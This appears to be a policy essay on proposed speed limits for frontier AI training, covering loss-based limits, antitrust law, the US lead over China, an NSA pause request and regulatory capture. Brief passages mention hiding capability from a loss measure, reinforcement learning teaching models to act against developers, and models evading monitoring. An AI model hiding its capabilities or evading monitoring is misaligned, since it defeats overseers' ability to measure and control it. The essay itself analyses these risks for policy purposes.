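Comparing companies' models by loss per token is hard because each company splits text into pieces, called tokens, in its own way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 1.4 on the same word. If one company splits the word into two tokens and the other splits it into three, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.47. Under a limit of 0.70, the second company would appear to have crossed the limit when the first had only reached it. Measuring loss per character on the same text would fix this, but every company would have to keep that text out of its training data.

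Cheating is a bigger problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If the model gave tokens containing that letter a probability of one in a billion, and they made up 1% of the test, its average loss would rise by about 0.21, enough to hide more than a year of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would help, but as one part of a set of rules.

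Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One was cheating, which he thought a company could do with almost no sacrifice. The other two concern reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for good results. Loss does not measure this stage at all. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives his example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, even though it scored only 137 on Anthropic's capability index and o3 scored 149.

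Finally, he worried that if rules limited only the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning. He thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against their developers' intentions, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also cites Anthropic's point that companies could use the wait to find better training methods, and might then jump ahead as soon as the limit was lifted.

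Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are more directly related to the danger than loss is, but they are harder to define and give companies more to argue about. In the meantime, publishing loss can help companies see when a competitor speeds up, even if no limit is set. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, companies can hold back more easily if they soon learn of each other's accelerations. METR's staff analysed OpenAI's acceleration two days after the company published its figures.

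### Why the companies do not simply bind themselves

Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also sees a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company wants some assurance about its rivals before it slows down. Investors add to the pressure not to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the September endorsements. Altman postponed OpenAI's offering, saying the company needed to be able to make safety decisions with confidence. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

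American antitrust law makes it harder for AI companies to assure one another that they will slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a deal among competitors to limit output without asking whether it did any good. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that the ban protected public safety because cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Court replied that Congress had already chosen competition, and that a private group could not defend itself by arguing that competition was harmful.

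There is good reason for this suspicion. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of slowing the development of pollution controls, a technology that protected the public, by agreeing not to compete on it. The carmakers settled the case without admitting guilt.

Companies may legally lobby together for a statute that would slow all of them, and each may slow down on its own. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something each company could adopt individually. That is probably safer than a signed agreement, though a court could still infer an agreement from matching promises. Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. The administration dismissed the request for an exemption as "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted protection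 from competitors.

Being able to talk matters because, in experiments, groups of four sellers almost never kept prices up without talking but did so quite well once they could talk. The accord's regular meetings let the companies discuss safety standards, but they are most likely to need legal protection to discuss how fast each will train its next model.

### How much time the lead over China allows

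An agreement among the American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. Amodei wrote that how much democracies can slow down "will be limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian states. He expects Chinese projects to pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than that lead.

If the American companies are six months ahead and halve their speed while the Chinese companies keep theirs, the lead is gone after a year. The Americans make six months' worth of progress in that year, so they gain six months for safety work. If they cut their speed by only a quarter, the lead lasts two years, but they still gain six months. They cannot gain more time than their lead without falling behind, however little they slow down.

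Amodei hoped that slowing down would provide "even an extra year or two". Public Chinese models are only about three to seven months behind, so the American lead is well short of that. The lead may be somewhat longer in practice, because the American companies have better models they have not released, and followers that learn by copying would also slow down if the leaders did. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips, which should lengthen the lead. But China objects to those controls and may be less willing to join an agreement later because of them.

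He ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Those treaties depended on satellites to count missile silos, and no one can yet measure AI progress by satellite.

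Official contacts have not yet reached the first of these levels. Around Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited their missiles. Berkowitz found no sign in September that anyone in China was similarly reconsidering how fast to develop AI.

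### One agency and two companies

A government that wants restraint in a narrow field may need to ask only a couple of companies. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

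In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said these weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Dealing with only two companies made it easy for the agency to send the request and get a joint answer, but it did not give the agency control over that answer, at least in public.

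The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If other developers' models can find the same weaknesses a few months later, a pause is useful mainly for repairing the affected systems before then. Those repairs are a much smaller task than making advanced AI safe, so a few months may be enough for some of them. The agency is also an awkward choice to oversee this, since it breaks codes as well as protecting them.

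### Whose interests the rules would serve

Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to turn regulation to their own advantage. Karpf has similar doubts about letting the industry police itself. Stigler's theory partly supports both. An audit and evaluation system that costs $20 million a year would take 0.04% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $50 billion, but 20% if it is $100 million.

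The companies' lobbying gives reason to doubt that they would agree to slow down, but they have not always lobbied on the same side. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act while its chief executive publicly called for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required safety tests for the most expensive models. Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic said, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that opposed strict state AI laws and had more than $100 million behind it. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

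American cigarette makers defended their product together for decades. The AI companies look more like the CFC producers after DuPont broke with the others, so legislators who want stricter rules have at least one ally inside the industry. The accord is less encouraging. All the signatories had to agree with one another and with the White House, and the text they settled on added no legal duties.

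Amodei answers that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for safety, and that other companies copy good practices once those practices start to attract job candidates. He is judging his own company, and the effect of hiring on other companies' practices is hard to measure. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, which is somewhat better evidence of good faith because it gave competitors something useful.

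Whether a rule protects the leading companies from competition depends on its type. Audits burden small companies most, whereas a cap on capability would stop the most advanced company first and let the others catch up. A cap could still benefit the leading companies' shareholders, whether or not it made anyone safer, if it let each company spend several billion dollars less on the race without losing customers to the others.
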